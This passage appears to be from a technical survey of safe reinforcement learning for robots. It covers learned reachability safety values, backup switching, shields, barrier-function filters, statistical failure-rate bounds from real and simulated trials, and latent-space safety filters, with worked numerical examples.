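Massiani and colleagues recommended penalising the earliest state from which failure is certain. A designer can identify that state by hand for the cart, and a learned safety value makes this possible for plants without a braking formula. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, learned such a value from recordings of real cars driven at the limit of their grip. Its margin covers both collisions and loss of stability, since a swerve that misses the obstacle can still end in a skid. They used the value as a cost in constrained training and report larger safety margins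 than other methods in simulation and on a real car. The constraint still applies to an expected cost, so it has the same weaknesses as other such budgets.

In *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) build the minimum into the task value itself. At each step, their operator takes the smaller of the robot's expected task return and the safety value of its current policy. If the policy is heading for a collision, its safety value is negative, so the result is also negative, however high the expected return.

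Return and margin have different units, so the designer has to multiply the margin by a scale K. Suppose the reward is at most 1 per step and γ is 0.99, which allows returns of up to 100. Without this scaling, a safe state with a margin of 0.1 m would have a return capped at about 0.1, and the policy would have little reason to do its task. If 0.1 m is the smallest safety value of any safe policy at any rescuable state, the theorem requires a K of at least 1,010. As that smallest value approaches zero, the required K grows without limit. Choosing K therefore brings back part of the difficulty of choosing a penalty, and Rao and colleagues warn that a very large K can make training numerically unstable.

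For models with finitely many states, learning provably converges to the highest return available to any safe policy, assuming, among other things, that it first comes close to a safe solution. A neural version had an average violation cost of at most 0.03 per run in 11 simulated environments, with an adversary disturbing the robot and 1,500 test runs in each. On a one-legged hopper, it scored 3,267 points, against 1,170 for a policy with a separate safety filter. Other methods scored higher in a few environments, but usually with more violations. On a two-legged walker, for example, a Lagrangian method scored 3,963 to the new method's 2,870, but its violation cost was 0.25 per run instead of zero.

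### Why a learned safety value is not a proof

The theorems of El-Hajj, Rao and their colleagues show that the exact operator converges to the solution of an equation. A trained network only approximates that solution, and nobody has bounded its error at every state, so its value function is not a proof of safety. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantee no longer strictly holds once a neural network replaces the table of values.

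The errors can also make unsafe states look safe. Some solvers train a network to satisfy the differential equation at randomly sampled points. A function can satisfy the equation everywhere except along a crease and still be wrong, and training can miss the error because random samples almost never land on the crease. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (Jang and Xiao, 2026) proves that, without disturbances, any such function is at or above the true value, so any error overstates safety.

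Jang and Xiao therefore train towards two inequalities instead. The learned value must not exceed the margin, and in every state classified as safe, some command must keep the value from falling over time. If a function meets both conditions everywhere, every state it classifies as safe is safe. Training enlarges this set of states as far as it can within those limits and searches for counterexamples. Of the methods compared across nine obstacle layouts for a simulated car, only this one passed their checks for collisions and for unsafe states classified as safe. They do not claim that the trained network satisfies the inequalities everywhere.

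A sound verifier could prove that, since for unlimited time these are essentially the conditions on a control barrier function. The proof would hold however the network was trained, but it would not cover the commands that a policy picks. The size limits from the previous section also apply here, and they exclude the systems for which people most need learned values. *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function* (2024) reduces the work by certifying a learned value only locally while the robot runs. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability* (Muenprasitivej and Aksaray, 2026) provides only a statistical certificate.

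## Correcting unsafe actions while the robot runs

A designer who cannot prove that a policy is safe can still use a safety filter to replace unsafe commands before they reach the motors. This is often much easier than verifying the policy. The filter never analyses the policy's network, so the network can be any size.

With a safety filter, the safety argument depends only on the filter, the fallback that acts when the filter rejects a command, and the model that predicts what a command will do, including its assumptions about sensor accuracy. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a perfect filter, a robot that starts in its safe set never leaves it, whatever policy the learning algorithm produces. The protection therefore also covers training, when the policy is at its worst.

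### Switching to a verified backup

The oldest design, called run-time assurance or Simplex, pairs the learned policy with a simple backup controller that engineers have verified. At every step, a monitor selects which of the two controls the robot. For the cart, the backup brakes fully.

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that it is unsafe to use the popular rule of simulating the policy a short way ahead and switching to the backup if a crash is predicted, because the backup may take over too late. Suppose the cart is 1.5 m from the obstacle and moving at 2 m/s, the policy keeps commanding u = +1, and the monitor simulates 0.5 s ahead. The monitor predicts no collision now or at the next step. After 0.2 s it predicts one, but by then the cart is 1.08 m away at 2.2 m/s and needs 1.21 m to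 stop.

The monitor should instead use the recoverable set, which contains the states from which the backup provably keeps the robot safe. At each step, it does the following:

1. It predicts where the policy's command would take the robot by the end of the control period.
2. It checks that the robot stays safe on the way and ends in the recoverable set.
3. If so, it passes the command. If not, it gives control to the backup, which takes over from a state that is still recoverable.

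For the cart, the recoverable set is d ≥ v²/4, apart from a small margin. The monitor passes the first command of +1 because the cart would then need 1.10 m to stop and would still have 1.295 m available. It rejects the second command, and the cart stops with 19 cm to spare.

How long this rule can leave the untrusted controller in charge depends on the backup. If the backup braked at just 1 m/s², it would need 2 m to stop from 2 m/s, so it would have to take over much earlier. Miller and colleagues instead train the switching rule by reinforcement learning, with a reward designed so that the rule that maximises it is safe. In most of their simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller drove for more of the time under the trained rule. Their proof covers the optimal rule in a finite model, so a trained rule that only approximates the optimal one still needs checking.

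### A shield computed from an automaton

Shields suit requirements about order and timing. Suppose a delivery robot moves one square per step and may spend at most four steps in a row in a hot room. Going two squares in and coming back takes three steps inside, and going three squares in takes five. Software computes the shield from the rule and an MDP of the robot:

1. It builds the product of the MDP and the rule's automaton, here a counter that enters a *failed* state at the fifth step in the room.
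2. It marks every product state in which the automaton has failed as lost. It then marks every state in which each available action could lead to a lost one, and repeats this until it finds no more.
3. While the robot runs, the shield passes an action only if it cannot lead to a lost state, and otherwise substitutes one that cannot.

If the robot is on the second square after two steps inside, it may wait or turn back, but the shield blocks it from going deeper. If it is on that square after three steps, it must turn back.

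Goodall and Belardinelli note in *RECREG* (October 2026) that such shields need a model of the surroundings in advance, which designers usually make pessimistic. For a robot with continuous states, the designer must also divide the states into cells and treat a whole cell as lost if any state in it is lost. This is sound but cautious, and the number of cells grows as fast as in the grids used to compute safety values.

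### A filter that changes the command as little as possible

A barrier-function filter adjusts the command instead of rejecting it. Emam, Notomista and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions*, describe the usual form, a small optimisation problem that the robot solves at every step. For the cart, it is to find the u that minimises

(u − the policy's command)², subject to h′ ≥ −h and −2 ≤ u ≤ 2.

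Here h = d − v²/4 is the cart's barrier function, with α = 1. At d = 1.5 and v = 2, h is 0.5 and h′ is −2 − u. The condition therefore becomes

−2 − u ≥ −0.5, or u ≤ −1.5.

The policy commands u = +1. The closest allowed command is −1.5, so the filter returns −1.5.

The three designs respond differently to the same command. In the table, the policy commands +1 in both states, and the shield uses a 0.1 s model of the cart and five possible accelerations: −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

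| Design | Command applied at 1.5 m and 2 m/s | Command applied at 1.295 m and 2.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Switch to the backup | +1 | −2 |
| Shield | +1 | −1 or −2 |
| Barrier filter | −1.5 | −1.8 |

The barrier filter acts earlier than the backup, while the cart still has half a metre to spare, and then brakes less abruptly. The designer can change this by adjusting α. With α = 10, the filter would let +1 through unchanged in the first state.

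### When the filter has no good answer

The optimisation problem may have no solution. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes deliver only 1.5 m/s², but the filter still uses d − v²/4. At 1.1 m and 2 m/s, the condition requires u ≤ −1.9, which the brakes cannot provide. So that the software always returns a command, Emam and colleagues add a slack variable, which lets the filter violate the condition but penalises violations heavily. The guarantee does not hold at any step that uses slack. Here the filter would return −1.5, and the cart would hit the obstacle because it needs 1.33 m to stop.

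Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, suggest checking a ratio before training. The ratio is the largest change that a command can make to the barrier function in one step, divided by the margin reserved for model error. They treat a ratio below 2 as a warning but not a sharp limit, since the filter worked on one task with a ratio of 1.38 and failed on another with a ratio of 0.91.

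Two conditions can also conflict. Suppose a trolley is following the cart closely, and a second condition requires u ≥ −1 to keep the trolley from hitting the cart, while the obstacle still requires u ≤ −1.5. Kushwaha and Biron give each condition its own slack and penalise the sum. With equal weights, the sum is 0.5 for every command from −1.5 to −1, so the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command. That is −1, which violates the obstacle condition by the full 0.5. A designer who cares more about the obstacle has to give its slack a larger weight. A better solution is a single barrier function for both dangers, which would slow the cart before the conflict arises.

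The filter can also fail in a subtler way because commands are held between samples. If the cart is at rest 1.5 cm from the obstacle, h′ is zero whatever the command, so the filter passes u = +2. Over the next 0.1 s the cart moves 1 cm and reaches 0.2 m/s. It then needs 1 cm to stop but has only 0.5 cm left. Requiring h to keep at least 90 per cent of its value over the full 0.1 s would limit the command to about 0.26 m/s². Emam and colleagues instead propose holding the policy's command but running the filter more often.

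Delay has a similar effect. If a braking command takes 0.1 s to reach the motors, a cart moving at 2 m/s travels 20 cm before it starts to brake. The filter should therefore evaluate h at the state the cart will be in when the command takes effect.

The model may be wrong in the states the trained policy visits. Kushwaha and Biron learned models of simulated robots from data and chose a margin that covered about 95 per cent of the model's errors under the policy that had collected the data. Under policies trained later, coverage fell to as low as 3 per cent. The first policy had varied its commands so little that the data showed little about each motor's effect. For one quadrotor, the model got the sign of one motor's effect wrong. Collecting data with larger random variations raised coverage to between 88 and 96 per cent on the quadrotor tasks.

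### Safe but stuck

A filter can enforce □clear, but it does not make the cart dock. Suppose a wheeled robot drives straight towards a goal with a pillar in the way. The allowed velocity closest to the commanded one is slower but has no sideways component, so the robot slows down and stops in front of the pillar. It stays there permanently because the policy keeps commanding forward motion and the filter keeps cancelling it. Kushwaha and Biron's review lists such deadlocks, along with conditions that no command can satisfy, as open problems for barrier filters.

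A policy that ignores the filter can also make the robot oscillate at the edge of the safe set. To finish the task, the policy has to learn a route around the pillar, and whether it does depends on how it is trained.

### Training with the filter in place

A policy trained without the filter may never learn to avoid unsafe commands, and the filter may then override it constantly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained with the filter may come to rely on it.

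A policy can rely on a filter without losing return if the filter is perfect and stays on the robot. Oh and colleagues prove that the best policy trained and run with such a filter achieves the same return as the best safe policy. The filter never alters a safe policy's actions, so the best filtered policy does at least as well as any safe policy. It cannot do better, because its filtered actions are also safe. The theorem requires a filter that intervenes only when an action would take the robot out of the largest possible safe set. A more cautious filter can lower the best achievable return.

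The theorem describes the optimum, but a filter can make it harder to find. At 1.5 m and 2 m/s, the cart's filter turns every command from −1.5 to +2 into −1.5. These commands all have the same outcome, so the learning algorithm gets no information about which way to adjust the policy. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes this effect for filters that switch to a fallback. In experiments by Kushwaha and Biron, the effect stopped 4 of 10 training runs from making any progress.

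One suggested fix is to credit the outcome to the command the robot executed instead of the one the policy proposed. Kushwaha and Biron tried this, and training still stalled. Emam and colleagues let the learning algorithm differentiate through the filter. This can help a robot with several motors, because part of the proposed command usually still affects what the robot does. Differentiating through the filter gives no signal for the cart here, because the executed command is −1.5 whatever the policy proposes.

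Penalising the filter's corrections removed the stalls. If the penalty is the square of the correction, it is 6.25 for a command of +1 and 2.25 for a command of 0, so moving towards −1.5 increases the policy's reward. Unlike a contact penalty, this one need not conflict with the task, because a policy can avoid it and keep the same behaviour by proposing the command that the filter would execute. The size of the penalty therefore doesn't change how the robot behaves under the best policy when the filter is in place.

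Some policies learn to work with a filter without a penalty in the reward. *FAITH* (2026) trains its task policy through a learned filter and adds no safety term to the reward. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses one filter for both training and deployment, and reports that policies learn to avoid unnecessary overrides because these disrupt the task. But both filters are learned, so they lack the guarantee of a verified one.

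A filter can help even if the designer adds it only after training. Kushwaha and Biron took 120 policies trained by other methods and tested them on fresh runs. With the filter, 114 passed a statistical safety test, compared with 78 without it.

### CBF-RL: training with the filter and removing it

A run-time filter is hard to use on a humanoid, which has limited computing power and noisy estimates of its own state. *CBF-RL* (Yang, Werner and colleagues, 2025) therefore filters commands only during simulated training and penalises the policy when its own commands violate the barrier condition or differ from the filtered ones. The policy then runs without the filter.

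They compared the parts of this method on a simple simulated task, in which a point robot has to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives the success rate over 1,000 random layouts:

| Training | Run with the filter | Run without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained behind an unpenalised filter came to rely on it, and without the filter it did worse than a policy that had never had one. The penalty seems to account for nearly all of the safety that remains once the filter is removed, since adding the filter in training improved the result by less than one percentage point. The filter helped more when random disturbances affected the robot's motion, where training with it gave 91.7 per cent, against 87.6 per cent without it.

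Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation and ran the policy on the real robot without further training. The robot located obstacles with a depth camera and avoided them even when its velocity command pointed straight at them. It also climbed stairs with 30 cm risers, where a policy trained without the filter and penalty stumbled.

Without the filter, the robot has no formal guarantee. The theorem in *CBF-RL* covers a point that moves exactly at the filtered velocity. It shows that h never falls below a small negative number, which shrinks to zero as the time step does. A humanoid does not follow velocity commands exactly, and without the filter nothing forces its commands to meet the condition. The evidence that the deployed robot is safe therefore comes from trials, and even in the simple simulation 7.3 per cent of the unfiltered runs failed. Restoring a guarantee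 would require verifying the trained network, or putting the filter back and bounding the error of the simplified model.

### RECREG: learning the backup too

RECREG is a shield for environments where outcomes are random and may be unknown at first. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to minimise the probability of ever breaking the rule. The backup policy's objective has no time discount, so a late violation counts as much as an early one.

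At each step, RECREG estimates the probability of a violation if the robot takes the proposed action and the backup acts from then on. If this probability is below the limit for that step, the robot takes the action; otherwise the backup acts. For example, a total risk budget of 1 per cent over 100 steps allows 0.01 per cent per step. Goodall and Belardinelli state that the total risk then stays within the budget, whatever the task policy does, provided that the backup's own risk from the start is also within the budget. Strictly, the two risks can add up, because the backup may fail before the shield has accepted any action. With a budget of 1 per cent and a starting risk of 0.2 per cent for the backup, the bound should be 1.2 per cent.

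The method also discourages the robot from relying on the shield. When the shield rejects an action, training sets that action's value to zero. Under the theory's assumption that rewards are never negative, a rejected action can never have a higher value than an allowed one.

How well RECREG works depends on what it knows about the surroundings. In a small Pacman game, the player had to collect food and avoid a ghost in 99 per cent of runs:

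| Source of the risk estimate | Average return (food is worth 1) | Runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Known transition probabilities | 0.995 | 99.7% |
| Probabilities estimated from experience | 0.063 | 98.4% |
| Risk learned directly, without a model | 0.912 | 89.4% |

Only the version with known probabilities met the requirement. The version with estimated probabilities came close but almost never collected the food, so it again stayed safe without finishing the task. The theorem for this version requires a minimum number of visits to every combination of state and action. With 8,124 states, a look-ahead of 20 steps and the error tolerance used in the experiments, the minimum is more than ten trillion visits per combination, so the theorem does not cover the trained shield.

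Goodall and Belardinelli also tried to speed up the backup's training with potential-based shaping in a grid world. One version computed the potential automatically from the rule's automaton, so that states closer to a violation were penalised more. This slightly destabilised learning, and RECREG converged to a worse policy. With the same shaping, a baseline that subtracts a fixed penalty for violations collapsed to a policy that was safe but received no reward. Another potential, based on the number of steps back to the automaton's initial state, improved learning for both methods.

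Potential-based shaping is supposed to leave the best policy unchanged, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that policy easily. The hints as written also fall outside the theorem behind this result, because they discount the potential at every step, whereas the backup's cost has no discount before a violation. The terms therefore do not fully cancel. In a shield, a badly trained backup can also harm task performance, because it makes more of the proposed actions look too risky to allow.

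## Statistical guarantees from trials and simulation

Proofs, certificates and safety filters all need a model of the robot and its environment, and for tasks such as folding towels, no model may be accurate enough. An engineer can still run the robot many times, count its failures and calculate a statistical upper bound on its failure rate. This method needs no equations of motion and works for any policy, but the trials must be independent and come from the conditions in which the robot will work.

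### What clean trials establish

Suppose the cart docks 50 times in a row without touching the obstacle. If it fails with probability p in each trial, the probability of 50 clean trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰. For p = 10 per cent this is only 0.5 per cent, so a failure rate that high is hard to reconcile with the record. The engineer chooses a small probability δ, usually 5 per cent, and rules out every failure rate at which a clean record would be less likely than δ. For N trials, the highest rate that remains solves (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, which gives

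p = 1 − δ^(1/N).

With δ = 0.05, this is close to 3/N.

| Clean trials | Bound on the failure rate | Time at 10 s per trial |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 8 minutes |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 minutes |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 8 hours |
| About 3 million | One in a million | 347 days |

Most tests fall in the top rows of this table. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number of trials per setting at 10 to 60. Even if every trial succeeds, 10 trials only show that the failure rate is below 26 per cent, and 60 trials that it is below 4.9 per cent.

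A single failure weakens the bound considerably. If the cart fails once in 300 trials, the engineer has to rule out the rates at which zero or one failure would be unlikely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ + 300p(1 − p)²⁹⁹ = 0.05.

The solution is about 1.6 per cent, compared with 1.0 per cent when there are no failures. A test that allows one failure needs 473 trials to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. For k failures, the left-hand side is the sum of the probabilities of 0 through k failures.

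Statisticians call 1 − δ the confidence, here 95 per cent. It measures how reliable the test is. If many engineers tested robots in this way, at most one in 20 would report a bound below their robot's true failure rate. Raising the confidence takes far fewer extra trials than lowering the bound. Making the bound ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, but reducing δ from 5 per cent to 10⁻¹⁶ takes only about 12 times as many.

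The bound applies to one trial, so the number of failures over time also depends on how often the robot does the task. A cart that docks 200 times a day and collides with something once in a thousand dockings will have a collision about every five days.

### Checking a learned safe set

A simulator makes millions of trials affordable, although the bound then covers only the simulated robot. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, use this to check safety values learned by a neural network. Their main example has three cars, with nine state variables in total, that drive at constant speed and must avoid each other by steering. The check works as follows:

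1. Claim as safe every state whose learned value is above some level.
2. Draw N random states from this set and simulate each one under the learned safety controller.
3. Count the k runs that end in a collision, and calculate the bound from N, k and δ.
4. If the bound is too high, raise the level, which shrinks the claimed set, and repeat.

Each repetition is another chance to draw a misleading sample, so the error probabilities add up. Lin and Bansal use δ = 10⁻¹⁶, so even a thousand repetitions would bring the total to only 10⁻¹³.

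For one set claimed to be safe, 731 of 3,684,118 simulated runs ended in a collision. This shows with 90 per cent confidence that at least 99.979 per cent of the set is safe. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ lowers that figure only to about 99.973 per cent.

An earlier version of the method accepted only sets with no observed collisions. It certified 56 per cent of the state space at a safety level of 99.999 per cent. Accepting some collisions lowered the level to 99.974 per cent but raised the certified share to 81 per cent.

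Lin and Bansal also retrained the network on simulated outcomes, weighting errors 1,000 times as heavily if they overstated safety. In a rocket-landing task with no-go zones, no set based on the original network reached 99.99 per cent, but after retraining, a set covering 19 per cent of the state space did.

### Conformal prediction and scenario optimisation

Two fields provide methods for this kind of bound. In split conformal prediction, an engineer scores each test run, for example by how far the cart overshoots its predicted stopping point. Suppose there are 99 runs and the 95th smallest overshoot is 4 cm. A new run from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its overshoot is at most 4 cm with a probability of at least 95 per cent. That probability is an average over all the sets of 99 runs the engineer might have drawn. For this particular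 set, the engineer can say with 95 per cent confidence that at least 91 per cent of future runs will stay within 4 cm.

In scenario optimisation, the engineer chooses the smallest safety margin that covers the overshoot in every sampled run, but may discard a few of the worst runs. Discarding four of the 99 gives a margin of 4 cm again. The binomial formula for four failures in 99 trials then gives 95 per cent confidence that at most 9 per cent of future runs will exceed the margin.

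Lin and Bansal proved that this agreement holds in general. Any split conformal prediction problem can be rewritten as a scenario problem with discarded samples, and the bounds are the same. A developer who applies both methods to the same runs therefore does not gain a second, independent guarantee.

### Testing a black box against temporal-logic rules

Sakano and colleagues designed ROVER for regulators who can observe a robot but cannot inspect its policy. The regulator writes rules in signal temporal logic, records several runs and calculates each run's robustness score for every rule. For each rule, the regulator looks at the average score, the worst score and the average score among violations. If all three are strongly negative, the regulator recommends retraining. If the worst score is far below the average violation, the regulator asks for an analysis of rare, severe failures. The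 designer changes the reward and retrains the policy, and the regulator tests the new one.

The researchers tried this on a racing game and the TurtleBot3, with three rules for each and 100 runs per policy. After the designer increased the game's penalties for leaving the track and speeding, the car kept to its speed limit in 83 per cent of runs, up from 30. For the TurtleBot3, the designer raised the penalty for being near obstacles and added one for abrupt changes in turning. The robot then reached its goal in time in 54 per cent of runs, up from 18, but still broke the rule against long, sharp turns in 64 per cent. Sakano and colleagues report an average improvement of 43.8 per cent across the six rules, though the improvements in their tables average 39.5 percentage points. They also report a 27 per cent improvement in smooth driving on the physical robot, but that figure matches the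 simulated runs, where compliance rose from 9 to 36 per cent.

In the best result, 99 of 100 runs kept to the track, so the violation rate is at most 4.7 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. All these runs used the same track under fixed conditions and differed only in the policy's random choices, so the bound does not extend to another track. Sakano and colleagues state that ROVER does not address coverage or rare events. ROVER is better suited to finding which rules a policy breaks than to showing that violations are rare.

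### Combining real and simulated trials

Real trials are slow and simulators are inaccurate, so several groups combine a few real trials with many simulated ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) presents SureSim, a method that pairs each real trial with a simulated one using the same object in the same position. The pairs show how far off the simulator is on average.

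Suppose the cart docks in 90 per cent of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 paired trials, it docks 46 times in the simulator and 41 times in reality. In these pairs, the simulator overestimates the docking rate by 10 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 80 per cent. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the correction. If the difference between simulation and reality varies a lot from pair to pair, the simulated runs add little.

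Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, using a policy trained only to put a tomato on a plate. They scored each trial from 0 to 1 for partial progress. One estimate of the average score combined 60 objects, tested both on the real robot and in simulation, with 700 more tested only in simulation. The real and simulated scores for the 60 objects had a correlation of 0.72. The 90 per cent confidence interval was 0.16 wide, compared with 0.187 from the real trials alone. Adding simulation reduced the number of real trials needed for an interval of the same width by over a quarter.

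For a second policy, π₀, which can handle several tasks, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving about 20 per cent. Without the hardest of the four starting positions, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the saving disappeared. The policy did well from the other three positions, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. This is discouraging for safety testing, where the policies of interest rarely fail.

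Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Sim2Val* that, with unlimited simulation, a correlation of ρ between simulated and real results reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction ρ². The reduction is 25 per cent for a correlation of 0.5 and 81 per cent for 0.9. Their simulator reconstructed recorded driving scenes so well that the correlation was 0.995. With 138 real and 781 simulated events at intersections, they estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle as precisely as with 807 real events alone.

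On a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and simulation did not help. The researchers then used 50 of their 200 pairs to train a network that corrected the simulator, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 real trials would now be as informative as 200. However, this figure excludes the 50 training pairs, and the measured variance fell by only 6 per cent.

Pairing is impossible if nobody can measure the real starting position precisely. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a network to predict success from a photograph of the starting scene. For a block-stacking task, it used 5,000 simulated runs, 100 real runs and 200 photographs of real scenes in which the robot did not move. The real runs correct the network's bias, so its predictions need not be accurate on average.

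*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (Chen and Weng, 2026) uses real trials to compute a confidence interval for a robot's success rate, and uses simulators only to choose the bets in that calculation. For every possible success rate, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the rate is wrong. For example, if the rate being tested is 50 per cent and the simulators predict 90 per cent success, the bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1.8 after each real success and by 0.2 after each real failure. If the true rate were 50 per cent, the bet would be fair, and the gambler would have at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20 units. Six successes in a row give 34 units, so the engineer rules out 50 per cent. The rates that are not ruled out form the confidence interval. A bad simulator leads to bad bets and a wider interval, but the interval remains valid.

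In the experiments, the intervals were on average 52 per cent narrower than those of other valid methods, and 32 per cent narrower with 30 or fewer trials. The experiments included tests of a humanoid, a four-legged robot and a wheeled robot with an arm. For the last two, the "simulators" were synthetic probability distributions rather than models of the robots.

Simulators also help to rank policies, but this needs a different kind of agreement with real results. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real results across policies. This supports using simulation to choose the better policy, but it does not show that the simulator can predict which trials of one policy will fail, or that the simulated failure rate is accurate. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), for example, policies scored slightly higher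 in a learned simulator than in reality, despite a strong correlation.

All these methods estimate averages. An interval 0.16 wide can help a designer choose between policies, but it is far too wide to show that collisions occur in fewer than one in a thousand runs.

### How statistical guarantees fail

However careful the testing, a bound from trials applies only to the conditions tested, and testers rarely have a random sample of a robot's working conditions. Suppose the cart never fails on a dry floor but hits the obstacle in 20 per cent of runs on a wet one, and the floor is wet in one run out of 20. Three thousand clean trials on a dry floor give a bound of one in a thousand, but the true failure rate is one in a hundred. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at Toyota Research Institute ran 1,800 real trials in random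 order, with evaluators who did not know which policy they were testing. When the team changed the test conditions, success rates fell on most tasks.

People can also change the conditions by reacting to the robot. Drivers, for example, may grow more aggressive around autonomous cars. Trials from before the robot's introduction miss such reactions, and simulations that replay recorded movements are a poor substitute. *Sim2Val* compared driving simulations in which other road users followed fixed paths with simulations in which they reacted. The correlation between the two was only 0.43 for whether a car at an intersection came within one second of a collision. Engineers can collect new trials after a limited launch, but they have to stop relying on the old ones if people's behaviour has changed.

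Retraining produces a new policy, so the count of failure-free trials restarts from zero. If the designer trains on the cases that failed, the next test also needs new cases. Results from earlier policies can still reduce the number of new trials needed. One experiment in *X4Val* combined 200 evaluations of the current driving policy with 1,000 evaluations of each of five earlier ones. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4 per cent, compared with using the 200 alone.

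A team can also get a good result by choosing when to stop testing. If the true failure rate is 5.8 per cent, a batch of 50 trials has a 5 per cent chance of containing no failures. A team that runs up to ten batches and reports only the first one without failures has a 40 per cent chance of finding such a batch. Snyder and colleagues warn that adding trials to an inconclusive fixed-size test also invalidates it. The engineer should either fix the number of trials in advance or use a sequential test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data. Snyder and colleagues' sequential test for comparing two policies needs up to 32 per cent fewer trials than earlier ones. Chen and Weng's intervals also remain valid no matter when the engineer stops.

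If a simulator has no wet floors, a million simulated runs contain no information about them. Only real trials can reveal the hazard, and 60 trials have a 55 per cent chance of missing one that occurs in one run in a hundred. Some methods, including the usual ones in *Sim2Val* and *X4Val*, estimate the uncertainty of the correction from the spread of the observed differences between simulator and robot. If the two agree in all 60 pairs, there is no spread, so the interval keeps shrinking as the engineer adds simulated runs, even though the simulator still lacks the hazard. SureSim's interval cannot shrink below a limit set by the 60 pairs. When Badithela and colleagues used one simulator to stand in for reality, they found signs that the *Sim2Val* intervals became less reliable with more simulated runs.

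It is more efficient to create a known hazard on purpose. If the cart completes 300 trials on a wet floor without failing, its failure rate there is below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. If the floor is wet in at most one run out of 20, wet floors then add at most 0.05 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

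## Robots that act from camera images and language

Suppose somebody tells a household robot, "bring the hot soup to the table". The robot has only a camera image, whereas the cart had sensors that measured both numbers in its state, distance and speed. Even a small image, 256 pixels square, contains 196,608 numbers, and none of them is the level of the soup or the distance to a child. Nobody has equations that predict the next image from the present one and a motor command, so methods that need a model of the system being controlled cannot be used.

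The specification has the same difficulty. "Never spill" is □¬spilled, but a learned classifier has to decide from the image whether *spilled* is true, and another has to decide whether a person is near. A false alarm only stops the robot, whereas a miss makes a violation look like compliance. If a detector misses a nearby person in one frame out of 1,000, independently each time, then at 15 frames a second it misses one about every 67 seconds on average. Real misses tend to cluster, because a detector that doesn't recognise somebody crouching behind a chair may miss them in every frame until they stand up. Accuracy per frame is therefore a poor guide to whether the robot satisfies a rule that must always hold.

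### A safety filter inside a learned model

One response is to learn the missing model from video. The learned model, called a world model, is a neural network that predicts what the robot's sensors will show next. Its encoder compresses each image into a shorter list of numbers called the latent state, and its transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, used such a model to keep a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They built their latent safety filter as follows:

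1. They recorded 1,300 runs: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which the arm picked up the bag cleanly and 150 in which it spilled sweets.
2. They trained a world model on the recordings.
3. They marked the images that showed a spill, and trained a classifier to score safe latent states above zero and failed ones below. This score replaces the margin, which for the cart was the distance d.
4. They computed a safety value by reinforcement learning, with the world model in place of the plant. All these practice runs took place inside the model, so they spilled no real sweets.
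5. At run time, 15 times a second, the filter predicts the latent state that the proposed action would lead to. If its value is above 0.3, the arm executes the action. Otherwise a backup policy, also learned in step 4, takes over.

The classifier alone would react too late. In one run of a simulated task, an arm had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier reported a failure only at step 28, when they had fallen.

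To measure how much accuracy was lost by using images, Nakamura and colleagues also built a filter for a simulated car whose true safe set they could compute on a grid. The filter that used images wrongly classed 0.3 per cent of states as safe, compared with 1.1 per cent for a similar filter that was given the car's exact position. Starting from 250 states where safety was possible, the image filter's backup policy avoided the obstacle in 240 cases and the other filter's policy in 246.

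The manipulation results were as follows:

| Task policy | Runs with a failure, no filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated block lifting | 18 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Skittles, policy trained on a risky grasp | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Skittles, policy trained on a safe grasp | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The block-lifting policy was trained with a penalty for knocking blocks over but still knocked them over in more than a third of runs. The filter reduced how often this happened without stopping the arm from attempting the task. With the Skittles, it also made spills smaller, and three of the four that remained involved a single sweet.

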